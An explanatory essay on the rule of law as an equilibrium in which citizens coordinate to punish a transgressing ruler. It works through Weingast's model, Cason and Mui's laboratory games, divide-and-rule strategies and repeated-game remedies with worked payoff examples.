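# The rule of law as an equilibrium of citizens coordinating to punish transgressors

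## What keeps a ruler within the law

The rule of law, in its narrow sense, means that the people who govern keep to rules they have announced in advance. The economist Friedrich Hayek wrote in 1944 of a government "bound by rules fixed and announced beforehand", and John Locke, in 1690, defined arbitrary power as governing without settled standing laws. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, place both definitions in a tradition that goes back to Aristotle. They also note that many people now use the phrase more broadly, to include human rights, democracy and anything else they find attractive in a society. Even in the narrow sense, it is hard to explain why a ruler, the person or body that holds state power, would obey rules that he could break.

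The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) that a ruler obeys the law when he expects citizens to act together against him if he breaks it. He will seize a group's property if he expects only scattered complaints, but not if he expects joint resistance that would leave him worse off. On this view, the main difficulty is getting citizens to coordinate, because they are many, their interests differ, and they may disagree about which acts transgress the limits on the ruler's power. Weingast modelled this problem as a game and applied the result to several cases, including England's Glorious Revolution of 1688.

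### The unenforced enforcer

A market economy needs a state strong enough to catch thieves and make debtors pay, but such a state can also take its citizens' wealth. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, concluded that thriving markets depend on both sound economic design and a political foundation that limits confiscation. Federations face the same problem. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, consider independent states that pool resources for a common defence. The more the states hand over, the better the central government can protect them, but the harder it is for them to resist if it encroaches on them.

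A ruler's power to take what his subjects produce can leave him worse off. The economist Roger Myerson, in *Justice, Institutions, and Multiple Equilibria*, works through a case in which a subject decides how much to invest and a leader then decides who gets the product. Suppose planting an orchard costs 10 and the fruit is worth 30 to the leader. If he could commit to covering the planter's costs, he would gain 20. But once the trees bear fruit, he does best to take it without paying. The planter expects this and doesn't plant. Even an absolute monarch may therefore want limits on his own future power, but he still needs a way to make them binding.

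Private people who distrust each other can sign a contract because a court can enforce it. As Fearon (2006) points out in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, no third party can hold a ruler to a contract. A text from the Hoover Institution compares the government to a babysitter who takes a toy from one child and gives it to another. The child gives in for the evening and complains when the parents come home, but citizens have no higher authority to complain to.

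Adding institutions to restrain a ruler leaves open the question of who restrains the institutions. In *Toward a General Theory of Constitutional Design*, Klochko and Ordeshook start from James Madison's warning in *The Federalist* that a "mere demarcation on parchment" is not enough to prevent tyranny, and ask who enforces a constitution. If a powerful group outside the constitution does, someone must restrain that group. If a supreme court does, someone must enforce the limits on the court. If that someone is the legislature or the president, whose own powers the constitution limits, the argument is circular. Fearon observes that liberal thinkers since Locke have not put much trust in finding virtuous rulers either. The temptations are too strong, and in a bitter enough contest almost any faction can believe it is right to keep the other side out of power.

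In Weingast's account, the chain of enforcers ends with the citizens, because nobody needs to force them to punish a transgression if each prefers to take part whenever enough others do. Whether that can happen is a question for game theory, which studies choices in which each person's best action depends on what others do.

### Equilibrium and coordination

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. Drivers who all keep to the right are in equilibrium because anyone who switched to the left alone would crash. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. When everyone at a concert stands, nobody sees better than if everyone sat, but anyone who sits down alone sees nothing. Calvert and Johnson (1998), in *Interpretation and Coordination in Constitutional Politics*, warn that political equilibria may also be wasteful or unfair, and that a military dictatorship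 can be an equilibrium just as a democracy can.

In a prisoner's dilemma each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two flatmates share a kitchen that each can clean or neglect. With Calvert and Johnson's payoffs, the first number in each cell going to the first flatmate, the game looks like this:

| | Second cleans | Second neglects |
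|---|---|---|
| **First cleans** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **First neglects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A flatmate who neglects the kitchen gets 3 instead of 2 if the other cleans, and 1 instead of 0 if the other does not. So the only equilibrium is for both to neglect it and get 1 each. Trust does not help, because even a flatmate who is certain that the other will clean does better by not cleaning.

A coordination game has several equilibria, and each player's best choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Two friends who cannot reach each other by phone must each go either to the café, which the first prefers, or to the pub, which the second prefers:

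| | Second goes to café | Second goes to pub |
|---|---|---|
| **First goes to café** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First goes to pub** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Each friend's choice here depends on what he expects the other to do. If he is sure the other will be at the pub, he goes to the pub. If he isn't sure, he has to guess. Suppose each goes to his own favourite place two times in three, so that neither can do better by changing his own odds. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each gets an average payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 he would get by meeting at the other's favourite.

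Weingast treats the policing of rights as a coordination problem in which citizens lack grounds for confidence that others will join them in resisting a ruler. Asymmetries among the citizens make this problem hard for them to solve without help. If resistance were a prisoner's dilemma instead, each citizen would stay home even when certain that everyone else was marching, and only an enforcer could change that.

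Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Flatmates who expect to live together for years can keep the kitchen clean if each stops cleaning when the other neglects it, provided they agree on what counts as neglect. Calvert and Johnson imagine one player who believes that both should cooperate in odd-numbered rounds and another who believes they should do so in even-numbered rounds. In the kitchen, one flatmate would clean alone in week one and the other alone in week two. Each would see the other's absence as a breach and stop cleaning, even though either schedule would have worked if they had agreed on it.

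### How people come to expect the same thing

A focal point is the outcome people expect one another to choose because it stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), and Myerson illustrates it with a parlour game. Strangers with name tags sit in a circle, and each writes down one name without consulting the rest. If all the names match, the person named gets $200 and everyone else gets $100; otherwise nobody gets anything. Just before they write, someone walks in, sets a shiny crown on one player's head and leaves. The crown changes none of the payoffs, but the players may well all write its wearer's name. Among people who mark their leaders with a staff, a staff might work where a crown would not. People would not follow either symbol against their own interest. If each player instead earned $100 every time anyone wrote that player's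 name, all would write their own names, even if someone were wearing the crown.

The same effect can decide who gets a piece of property. Myerson takes up a puzzle from the economist Kaushik Basu about why a visitor pays a taxi driver when the two are alone in the street. Suppose the $20 fare has fallen on the ground between them. Each can claim it or walk away, and if both claim it, they fight and both lose. On the next street, a similar driver faces a pedestrian who has dropped $20 but never took a ride. The payoffs are identical, yet the driver gets the money from his passenger and the pedestrian keeps hers, because the people in each encounter share an idea of who owes what to whom. Even entirely selfish people will act this way if each expects the other to insist on what they are due.

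Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. An office manager who writes separately to ten colleagues that Friday's meeting is off has informed them all, but none of them can tell whether the others know, and some may turn up to be safe. One message to the whole group, with all the names visible, removes the doubt. The crown helps for the same reason, since every player sees it and sees the others looking at it. Citizens who each privately think the ruler is a thief are like the colleagues who got separate messages, because none of them can tell whether the others think so too.

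A limit on a ruler is self-enforcing if he respects it without an outside enforcer, because breaking it would leave him worse off. A café owner whose regulars come mainly for each other's company faces a similar choice. If he doubles his prices, a regular who moves across the street alone loses her friends and hardly hurts him, so she stays and pays. If the regulars would all move together, he is better off keeping his prices where they are. A visitor would then see fair prices and no boycott, and might attribute the prices to the owner's good nature.

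A ruler's power and the limits on it can both rest on what people expect each other to do. In a fable of Myerson's, islanders who would otherwise fight over every prize agree to follow the announcements of a leader, who might be the tallest among them or the winner of a chess tournament. Each obeys because he expects the others to. They can also share an understanding that a leader who oversteps certain bounds loses his office, and that everyone will then ignore his announcements. But this reasoning gives no particular grounds to expect liberty, and the fable has another equilibrium in which everyone gives way to a bully.

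### Forerunners and a rival account

Galligan and Versteeg (2013), in *Social and Political Foundations of Constitutions*, find an early form of the idea in David Hume, who observed that force is always on the side of the governed and that rulers have only opinion to support them. Weingast's more immediate sources date from the years just before his article. In *Why a Constitution?* (1989), Russell Hardin argued that a constitution is a convention rather than a contract, which would need an outside enforcer and the consent of every party. *Social Yes; Contract No* (Hardin 2014) repeats his explanation that a constitution lasts because people usually do better by acquiescing in the rules they have than by trying to move everyone to new ones. In *Democracy and the Market* (1991), Adam Przeworski asked why the losers of elections do not fight. His *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* describes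 a coin toss for office, in which losers comply because they may win a later toss, and winners toss again because a refusal could bring violent resistance. Fearon's version of the model shows when this works. If fighting would destroy a fifth of the country's income and the rich would win a fight seven times in ten, both rich and poor prefer elections as long as the rich can expect to win between 56 and 76 per cent of them. Peter Ordeshook (1992) added that a constitution has to be clear because it competes with ethnicity, language and race as a basis for coordination, and Randall Calvert (1995) treated social institutions in general as equilibria. Calvert and Johnson later objected to Hardin and Ordeshook that no founding agreement settles matters for good, since each dispute over what the rules mean is a new coordination problem.

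Weingast's theory is a form of the sanction account, the view that law binds the powerful through the penalties they expect for breaking it. The rival view, the acceptance account, is that law binds the powerful because they treat it as a standard they ought to follow. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made this view famous.

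## The basic game between a ruler and two groups of citizens

The simplest version of Weingast's game has three players, a ruler and two groups of citizens, A and B. The ruler moves first. He either keeps within the limits on his power or transgresses against both groups, for instance by seizing part of their property. A and B see his move, and each then chooses, without knowing the other's choice, whether to challenge him or acquiesce. A group that challenges him loses something whether or not the challenge works. A challenge works only if both groups join in, so the ruler stays in office if either group acquiesces.

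The economists Timothy Cason and Vai-Lam Mui turned this model into a laboratory game in *Communication and Coordination in the Laboratory Collective Resistance Game* (2007) and developed it further in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (2012). As reconstructed here, the payoffs give a lawful ruler 6 and each group 8. If a transgression succeeds, each group loses 6, but the ruler gains only 3 from each because half of what he seizes is wasted. A group loses 1 by challenging him.

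Let group A be a country's landowners and group B its merchants. In each cell below, the first number is the ruler's payoff, the second the landowners' and the third the merchants'. If the ruler has kept to the limits, the groups face these payoffs:

| | Merchants acquiesce | Merchants challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Landowners acquiesce** | 6, 8, 8 | 6, 8, 7 |
| **Landowners challenge** | 6, 7, 8 | 0, 7, 7 |

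If he has robbed them both, they face these:

| | Merchants acquiesce | Merchants challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Landowners acquiesce** | 12, 2, 2 | 12, 2, 1 |
| **Landowners challenge** | 12, 1, 2 | 0, 7, 7 |

In this version, the ruler can only rob both groups or neither. Cason and Mui's full game also lets him rob one group and pay off the other, which makes resistance much harder.

### Two equilibria

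Neither the merchants nor the landowners challenge a lawful ruler, because each group gets 8 by acquiescing and 7 by challenging, whatever the other does. Together they could depose him, but each would lose 1 and gain nothing. This restraint matters to the ruler as much as the threat of being deposed does, because obeying the law is worth more to him if it keeps him in office. If he had a one in four chance of losing office even when he obeyed the law, lawful rule would be worth 4.5 to him instead of 6.

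After a transgression, each group's best choice depends on what the other does. If the landowners acquiesce, the merchants get 1 by challenging and 2 by acquiescing, so they acquiesce. If the landowners challenge, the merchants get 7 by joining them and 2 by acquiescing, so they join. Both "all acquiesce" and "all challenge" are therefore equilibria. Game theorists call this kind of coordination game a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

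If the ruler expects both groups to acquiesce, he robs them and gets 12. If he expects both to challenge, robbing them would bring him 0, so he keeps to the limits and gets 6. The whole game therefore has one equilibrium with a tyrant and another with limited government. In the second, the groups' threat to challenge is credible because, once the ruler has transgressed, a group that is sure the other will challenge gains 5 by challenging too.

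The groups can also respond at random. If each challenges one time in six, the other gets 2 on average whether or not it challenges, so it has no reason to change. Both then challenge together only one time in 36, so the ruler robs both groups. This third equilibrium is fragile because a group that came to think the other even slightly more likely to challenge would challenge for certain.

### How confident each side has to be

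Citizens are rarely sure what others will do. Let *p* be the probability the merchants assign to the landowners challenging a transgression. If the merchants challenge, they get 7 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 6*p* on average. If they acquiesce, they get 2 for certain. Challenging is at least as good on average when 1 + 6*p* ≥ 2, or *p* ≥ 1/6.

The ruler's choice similarly depends on the probability *q* he gives to a joint challenge. If he transgresses, he gets 12 if the groups fail to act together and 0 if they do act together, so his expected payoff is 12(1 − *q*). Lawful rule gives him 6. He therefore does at least as well by ruling lawfully when *q* is at least 1/2.

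Of these two probabilities, *p* concerns one group and *q* concerns both. Suppose the ruler thinks each group is 70 per cent likely to challenge, independently of the other. The chance that both will challenge is 49 per cent, so he transgresses, even though he thinks each group is more likely to resist than not. To deter him, each would have to be about 71 per cent likely to challenge.

With these payoffs, a ruler takes a large risk by robbing both groups at once. Each group will acquiesce only if it thinks the other is more than five-sixths likely to do the same. In the first ten rounds of Cason and Mui's sessions, the groups jointly defeated 69 per cent of attempts to rob them both. At that rate, the ruler's expected payoff from robbing both is about 3.7, compared with 6 for leaving them alone.

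Changing a single payoff can move either threshold a long way:

| Payoffs | A group challenges if the other's chance of challenging is at least | The ruler holds back if the chance of a joint challenge is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Cason and Mui's original numbers | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| A group that challenges alone gets −3 instead of 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nothing goes to waste, so a successful robber gets 18 instead of 12 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
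| A deposed ruler keeps 4 instead of 0 | 1/6 | 3/4 |

A ruler who jails or ruins anyone who resists alone can make it three times as hard to get citizens to resist, even though the payoff to resisting together does not change. A ruler with money abroad and a safe place of exile is harder to deter because he loses less if he is deposed. If exile were worth more than 6 to him, he would break the law even if he were certain to be deposed for it.

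A group's threshold for challenging also depends on the size of the theft. If a transgression takes *L* from each group and a group loses *c* by challenging, the threshold is *c*/*L*, which is 1/6 in the original numbers. When the ruler takes only 2 from each group, each must think the other at least 50 per cent likely to challenge. When he takes less than 1, neither group will challenge even if it is certain the other will, because it would lose more by challenging than the ruler takes. Seven thefts of 0.9 would take more from each group than one seizure of 6, yet groups that judged each theft separately would challenge none of them. To stop a ruler who steals in small steps, citizens have to treat a minor breach as a sign that more will follow.

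### The same law under two regimes

Suppose two countries have the same people, wealth and written constitution, which forbids the ruler to seize property. In one, landowners and merchants expect each other to challenge a seizure, and the ruler gets a payoff of 6. He gets 12 in the other, where they expect each other to acquiesce. Each combination of choices has the same payoffs in both countries, so the outcomes differ only because the groups' expectations do. Changing the wording of the second country's constitution would not help unless it changed those expectations.

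Acquiescence is therefore poor evidence of consent. The citizens of the second country get 2 each and would all prefer 7. They need not be more timid than their neighbours or more devoted to their ruler. Every one of them might hate the seizures, and the regime could still last for decades. It could also fall quickly, since each group will resist once it believes the chance that the other will resist is above 1/6.

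In the country with limited government, the groups never carry out their threat to challenge the ruler. The three players' payoffs add up to 22 under lawful rule, 16 if the groups don't resist robbery, and 14 after a joint challenge. Once robbed, the groups do better by fighting together, since each gets 7 instead of 2, but all three players do better under lawful rule than after a joint challenge.

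But a long record of good government is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because a threat that nobody carries out is hard to check. Over a generation of lawful rule, the merchants' confidence in the landowners' support might fall from 90 per cent to 10 per cent while taxes stayed the same and the courts stayed open. Nobody would learn that the protection had gone until a ruler suspected as much and seized something.

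The model doesn't depend on the ruler's character. The rulers who get 6 in one country and 12 in the other may be equally greedy. Weingast's result is that a ruler can be restrained without being virtuous, though virtue can still make a difference. If robbing his subjects troubled a ruler's conscience as much as a loss of 7, he would get 5 from robbing them and 6 from leaving them alone, so he would hold back even if everyone were certain to acquiesce.

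### The people inside the groups

The game treats landowners as one player and merchants as another, but the members of each group do not decide anything together unless something makes them. The game therefore leaves out free-riding, in which people enjoy the benefit of a joint effort and leave the work to others.

Suppose there are a thousand merchants, at least 600 of whom must march for their group's challenge to count, and the landowners are already marching. Each merchant has the same payoffs that the whole group has in the game. If the revolt succeeds, a merchant who marched gets 7 and one who stayed at home gets 8. If it fails, the marcher gets 1 and the other gets 2. Staying at home is therefore better by 1 unless a merchant's own presence decides the result. In that case she gets 7 by marching and 2 by staying at home, so marching is better on average only if her chance of being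 decisive is more than 1/6.

In a large crowd, her chance of being decisive is much smaller. She is decisive only if exactly 599 of the other 999 march. If each of them marches independently, the chance of that is under 3 per cent, even at the most favourable rate of about 60 per cent. Within the group, the coordination game has turned back into something close to a prisoner's dilemma, and confidence that others will march no longer solves it.

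Leeson (2011), in *Government Clubs and Constitutions*, reaches a similarly pessimistic view by comparing governments with private clubs. A club has residual claimants, people who keep whatever revenue is left after costs, and they earn more when the club follows its constitution. Clubs also compete for members, who can join the club whose rules they prefer. Leeson argues that these features make a club's constitution self-enforcing, and that a government's constitution isn't self-enforcing because governments lack them. The merchant in the crowd faces a similar problem, because the gains from restraining the ruler are large but spread over everyone, and no one gets enough of them to make marching worthwhile.

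One reply is that the members of a group can punish each other for staying at home. Suppose that after a successful revolt the merchants who marched refuse to trade with those who did not, leaving each of those who stayed at home worse off by 2. Someone who expects the others to march now gets 7 by joining them and 6 by staying in. If nobody marches, nobody is shunned, and she still does better at home. The group again has two equilibria, and which one occurs again depends on what its members expect of each other. Hadfield and Weingast put this kind of problem at the centre of their later account of law. They assume neither a central authority able to impose penalties nor citizens already disposed to obey, and ask how ordinary people can sustain collective punishments such as withdrawing cooperation or damaging an offender's reputation. It helps that such punishments can be easy to impose,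 since a merchant who stops buying from one neighbour can usually buy from another. But someone still has to notice who stayed at home, which is easier in a guild than in a capital city.

A group's size alone need not prevent its members from acting together. In the model of *Missing Discussions* (2024), many citizens differ in how much they would lose by revolting. As these differences shrink, the majority acts almost like one person, with nearly all its members revolting when the average loss is below a certain level and nearly none when it is above. This supports treating a group as a single player, but it does not remove the incentive to free-ride. When a group is so large that no individual can change the result, anyone who revolts despite what he would lose must get something from taking part that he would not get by staying home, such as pride, the respect of his friends or a share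 of the spoils.

Experiments also give the simplification some support. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, replaced every individual player with a group and found the same rates of resistance and of divide-and-rule transgression. This suggests that groups do not reason very differently from individuals about when to resist. The result is weaker evidence about free-riding, because members of a group that makes one joint decision cannot leave the resisting to others.

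The objection is much weaker when the players are few or already organised. In the federation that de Figueiredo and Weingast studied, the players are member states, which can tax and command their own people. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk 2019) considers elites who want to deter the state from abusing its power but also rely on it to discipline defectors among themselves. In Ertürk's solution, elites act together to control how hard it is for the state to carry out its threats, and therefore whether those threats are credible. A ruler can easily jail one defiant landowner while the rest look on, but he may be unable to jail anyone if they all withhold their taxes and men.

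Dragu and Polborn (2013), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, look for resistance inside the government. A ruler needs administrators to carry out orders that violate people's rights, and each administrator's willingness to refuse may depend on what he expects his colleagues to do. If the law is common knowledge, it can coordinate those expectations. An official whose signature the ruler needs is also much more likely to affect the outcome by refusing than one merchant among a thousand. These replies suggest that Weingast's two players are best understood as organised bodies, or as small circles of people whose refusal would be noticed. To explain resistance by a crowd of strangers, the model would also have to include some private reason for each person to take part.

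### Failed revolts and new rulers

In the basic game, a joint challenge always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability *s*, and that a failed challenge leaves each group with 1 and the ruler with 12. A group that is sure of the other's support then expects 1 + 6*s* from challenging, so it will fight if *s* is above 1/6. But even a ruler who is certain that both groups will fight holds back only if *s* is at least 1/2.

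Between those values, the game has an equilibrium with open conflict. Suppose a joint challenge succeeds one time in three. The ruler gets 8 on average by transgressing, which is better than 6, and each group gets 3 on average by resisting, which is better than 2. So the ruler transgresses, both groups resist, and they lose two times in three. The claim that punishment is not seen under limited government therefore depends on the groups being strong as well as united. This example assumes that everyone knows the odds. If the groups disagreed about the ruler's strength, they would find it even harder to act together.

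The payoff of 7 after a successful challenge also assumes that the groups get back everything except what they lose in the fight. But the next ruler can seize property too. If the groups think he will rob them with probability *t*, a joint challenge is worth 7 − 6*t* to each. When *t* is 1/2, each group must think the other at least 1/3 likely to join, twice the original threshold. When *t* is above 5/6, neither will challenge even if it is sure the other would join. The groups' willingness to resist therefore depends on which equilibrium they expect under the next ruler. If they expect every ruler to steal, they have no reason to remove the present one, so he can steal safely.

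In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008), Myerson gives a reason for some optimism about successors. A contender for power needs supporters, who will take risks for him only if they expect a reward when he wins. Once he has defeated his rivals, he may no longer need them and will be tempted to break his promises. Supporters can foresee this, so a contender has trouble recruiting them if nothing would bind him after his victory. Leaders subject to constitutional constraints can therefore have an advantage over absolutists in the contest for power. This gives a new ruler a motive to accept limits, but only towards people whose help he needs. If he can win and hold office with the landowners alone, he has no such reason to keep his promises to the merchants.

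## How a ruler divides citizens, and whether repetition stops it

A ruler who can hold office with one group's help does not need to treat both groups alike. In the full version of Weingast's game, he can divide and rule by robbing one group, the victim, and giving part of the proceeds to the other, the beneficiary.

Suppose he robs the landowners. With Cason and Mui's numbers, they lose 6 as before, of which 3 reaches the ruler. He keeps 2 and passes 1 to the merchants. He therefore gets 8 instead of the 6 he would get by ruling lawfully, the landowners get 2 instead of 8, and the merchants get 9. The rules for a challenge are the same as before, and so is the order of the payoffs in each cell:

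| | Merchants acquiesce | Merchants challenge |
|---|---|---|
| **Landowners acquiesce** | 8, 2, 9 | 8, 2, 8 |
| **Landowners challenge** | 8, 1, 9 | 0, 7, 7 |

### Why both groups give in

The merchants do better by acquiescing whatever the landowners do. If the landowners acquiesce, the merchants get 9 by acquiescing and 8 by challenging. If the landowners challenge, the merchants get 9 by acquiescing and 7 by challenging. The landowners would get 7 if both groups challenged, but they can work out that the merchants won't. They would get 1 by challenging alone and 2 by acquiescing, so they acquiesce too.

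Lawful rule is then no longer an equilibrium of the game played once, because the ruler can always get 8 by robbing one group. The threat of a joint challenge can only stop him from robbing both. Robbing both has a higher expected payoff if he thinks the chance of a joint challenge is below 1/3, since 12 × 2/3 = 8. Above that, he robs only one.

Promises don't help either if the players care only about their own payoffs and play the game only once. A merchant who has taken the ruler's money gains nothing by marching, even if he promised to, and the landowners know this.

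The bribe is small compared with the damage. The landowners would gain 5 from a successful joint challenge and the merchants would lose 2, so a payment of 3 from the landowners to the merchants would leave both better off. But if the landowners pay first, the merchants can take the money and not join the challenge. If the landowners promise to pay after the victory, they will have no reason to do so once they have won. The ruler can also raise his own offer, and he would lose 8 if the challenge succeeded.

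The merchants would acquiesce even without a bribe, because acquiescing would leave them with 8 and a successful challenge would leave them with 7. With the bribe, they would lose 2 instead of 1 by helping the landowners. The larger loss matters if the merchants have scruples or think about what the ruler might do next.

Cason and Mui point to similar tactics outside politics. A defendant facing several plaintiffs can offer them different settlements, so that together they accept less than their claims are worth. Several airlines targeted particular unions when they won concessions through the bankruptcy courts. Some unions responded by forming Airline Workers United, an organisation that spanned occupations and companies.

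### Weingast's remedy

Weingast's answer is that the groups face the ruler repeatedly and can make their help depend on what has happened before. A trigger strategy is a plan to cooperate until someone defects and then never cooperate again. In his version, as Cason and Mui describe it, each group challenges every transgression, including one against the other group, as long as the other has always done the same. If either group ever acquiesces, neither will challenge again, and the ruler will rob both in every later period.

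Suppose the ruler robs the landowners and offers the merchants a bribe. If the merchants challenge the ruler, they get 7 now and 8 in every later period, because the ruler then goes back to lawful rule. If they acquiesce, they get 9 now and 2 in every later period.

Their choice depends on their discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. If δ is 0.9, a payment of 10 next period is worth 9 now, and the same payment a period later is worth 8.1. A payment of 1 in every later period is worth δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). The merchants therefore do at least as well by challenging when

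7 + 8δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 9 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

This simplifies to 6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/4. Above 1/4, they strictly prefer to challenge.

The other players then have no reason to depart from the plan. The landowners are sure of the merchants' help, so they get 7 by challenging, compared with 2 by acquiescing. The ruler would get 0 in any period when he transgressed, so he respects the limits and gets 6. The threat to stop challenging permanently is also credible, because once each group expects the other to acquiesce, neither gains by challenging alone.

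The ruler can make the merchants harder to win over by paying them more, but only up to a point:

| Amount the merchants receive | Ruler's payoff | Discount factor at which the merchants will challenge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1/7 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 7 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2/5 |

If the ruler hands over everything he gains, he is no better off than under lawful rule. Merchants with a discount factor above 2/5 will still resist him, so the remedy does not require much patience with these numbers.

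Repetition is less likely to stop a ruler from dividing citizens when his opportunities to rob them are far apart, because citizens then give less weight to the next one. A merchant who values next year at 90 per cent of this year has a discount factor of 0.9 if the ruler can rob someone every year. If the opportunities come fourteen years apart, the discount factor is about 0.23, and the merchant takes the bribe. It also falls if the merchant may have left before the next opportunity. Someone who is 80 per cent likely to have emigrated by then can have a discount factor of at most 0.2 for what happens at home.

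A more serious difficulty is that the merchants will challenge the ruler only if they think he is likely enough to turn on them after they acquiesce. Let *r* be the probability, in their view, that he will then rob them in every later period, and suppose that otherwise he keeps paying them, so that they get 9 each period. They challenge only if (7*r* − 1)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2. If *r* is 1/2, the discount factor δ must be at least 4/9. If *r* is 1/7 or less, they will not challenge him, however patient they are. Repetition therefore gives beneficiaries little reason to challenge the ruler if they believe he will always favour them, perhaps because he shares their religion or comes from their region.

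Repetition can sustain lawful rule even if the game has a known last round. Cason and Mui cite a result by Benoit and Krishna (1987) that implies this, because a single round of the game has several equilibria. A prisoner's dilemma has only one, so cooperation unravels: nobody cooperates in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Here, the ruler will certainly transgress in the last round, but whom he robs can depend on what the players did earlier. Suppose he pays the merchants in the last round if they resisted a bribe in the round before, and robs both groups if they took it. The merchants then give up 2 now to gain 7 in the next round, which is worth doing if δ is above 2/7. Lawful rule can therefore last through the second-to-last round.

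### What else repetition allows

Divide and rule can also last forever. Suppose the ruler robs the landowners and pays the merchants in every period, whatever anyone has done before. Both groups acquiesce, although they would jointly challenge him if he robbed them both. The merchants would be worse off if they resisted, and the landowners would be worse off if they resisted alone. The ruler would get 6 by obeying the law and 0 by robbing both groups, both less than he gets now, so he carries on. As Cason and Mui note, this is an equilibrium of the indefinitely repeated game, and it remains one however patient the players are.

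Several other patterns are equilibria too, if the players are patient enough to sustain lawful rule:

| Pattern | Ruler | Landowners | Merchants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful rule | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Always rob the landowners and pay the merchants | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Always rob the merchants and pay the landowners | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Alternate between the two groups | 8 | 5.5 on average | 5.5 on average |
| Always rob both | 12 | 2 | 2 |

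Lawful rule gives the ruler less than any other equilibrium. It is both groups' second choice, since each would most like to be the permanent beneficiary. The payoffs alone give no reason to expect lawful rule over the other equilibria. Repetition makes limited government possible but doesn't make it likely. A country can have patient citizens and a long history under the same rulers and still remain under divide and rule.

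### How the ruler can use repetition

In Weingast's equilibrium, the citizens remember who helped them, so a merchant who acquiesces today becomes a victim tomorrow. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler can remember too. He can keep paying the merchants as long as they acquiesce and make them the next victims if they resist. If the merchants believe he will do this, and that the landowners will then take the bribe, they expect 9 in every period if they acquiesce, or 7 now and 2 in every later period if they resist. The more they care about the future, the more reason they have to acquiesce.

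This threat can deter even merchants who would gladly give up something of their own to resist the ruler. Suppose that when the ruler robs someone, each unit he holds is as bad for the merchants as losing half a unit themselves. Acquiescing is then worth 9 − 4 = 5 to them, and a successful joint challenge, which leaves him with nothing, is worth 7. In a single round, they would join the landowners if they were sure the landowners would fight.

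But the merchants may not know whether the landowners would do the same for them. Cason and Mui consider a ruler who begins by robbing the landowners. If the merchants challenge him, he robs the merchants in the next period and offers the landowners the bribe. If the landowners take it, he goes on robbing the merchants. If they challenge him instead, he gives up and rules lawfully. Selfish landowners will join the merchants in challenging the ruler while they are being robbed themselves, but will take the bribe once he robs the merchants.

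With a discount factor of 0.9, merchants who acquiesce for good get 5 in every period, a discounted total of 50. If they resist and the landowners later support them, they get 7 in each of the first two periods and 8 in every period after that, a total of about 78. If the landowners do not support them, they get 7 in the first period, −3 in the second for fighting alone, and −2 in every period after that, a total of about −12. The merchants must therefore be at least 69 per cent sure that the landowners share their feelings before they will resist. In a single round, the landowners' feelings would not have mattered, because the landowners were going to fight anyway.

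A ruler who faces only selfish groups loses nothing by always robbing the same one. Once a beneficiary has resisted, he has a reason to switch victims, because that group may well resist again and the other may be easier to bribe. If both groups resist when he pays them, limited government begins only after a period of robbery and open conflict. In Weingast's equilibrium the ruler never transgresses, so the two accounts make different predictions, which can be tested in the laboratory.

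The ruler can carry out this threat only if he knows who resisted him. Cason and Mui infer that leaders have an incentive to watch how their subjects communicate. Writing in 2012, they mention a recent Chinese rule that required microblog users to verify their real names. They also think clubs and cafés with no political purpose can be dangerous to a ruler, because people who meet there learn which of their neighbours would take a risk for someone else.

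### Bribes the ruler never has to pay

In Weingast's game, the ruler pays a bribe each time he divides the citizens. In *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule* (Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier, 2004), the ruler can rob both groups because each knows he could bribe the other. The paper is about kleptocrats, rulers who run a state to enrich themselves. Acemoglu's examples in his lectures on the model, *Political Agency Gone Wrong* (2022), include Mobutu Sese Seko in Zaire and the Duvaliers in Haiti.

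In each period, the ruler announces taxes on two groups of producers. Either group can propose to remove him. If one does, he makes a new offer, and the second group decides whether to accept it or join the revolt. If it joins, the country becomes a democracy and stays one. To keep the second group on his side, the ruler taxes the rebels at the rate that raises the most revenue, exempts the second group and gives it everything he has collected.

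Suppose people work 1 per cent more when their take-home pay rises by 1 per cent. The tax rate that raises the most revenue is then one half. Let each group's welfare be 4 per period without taxes. At the one-half rate it falls to 1, and the ruler collects 2 from each group. If the landowners propose a revolt, he can offer not to tax the merchants this period and to give them the 2 he collects from the landowners. The merchants would get 6 this period and 1 in every later period, compared with 4 in every period if they refuse. They accept if their discount factor is 2/5 or less. Each group then foresees that the ruler would buy off the other, so neither proposes a revolt. The ruler taxes both groups at one half in every period and never has to make the payment.

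If the ruler also receives foreign aid worth 2 per period that would stop under democracy, he can offer the merchants 8, and they will accept if their discount factor is at most 4/7. Oil worth 2 per period raises the limit only to 3/7, because the two groups would share the oil if they removed him. When the groups are too patient for him to buy them off while taxing at the full rate, he has to tax them less, but he keeps his office.

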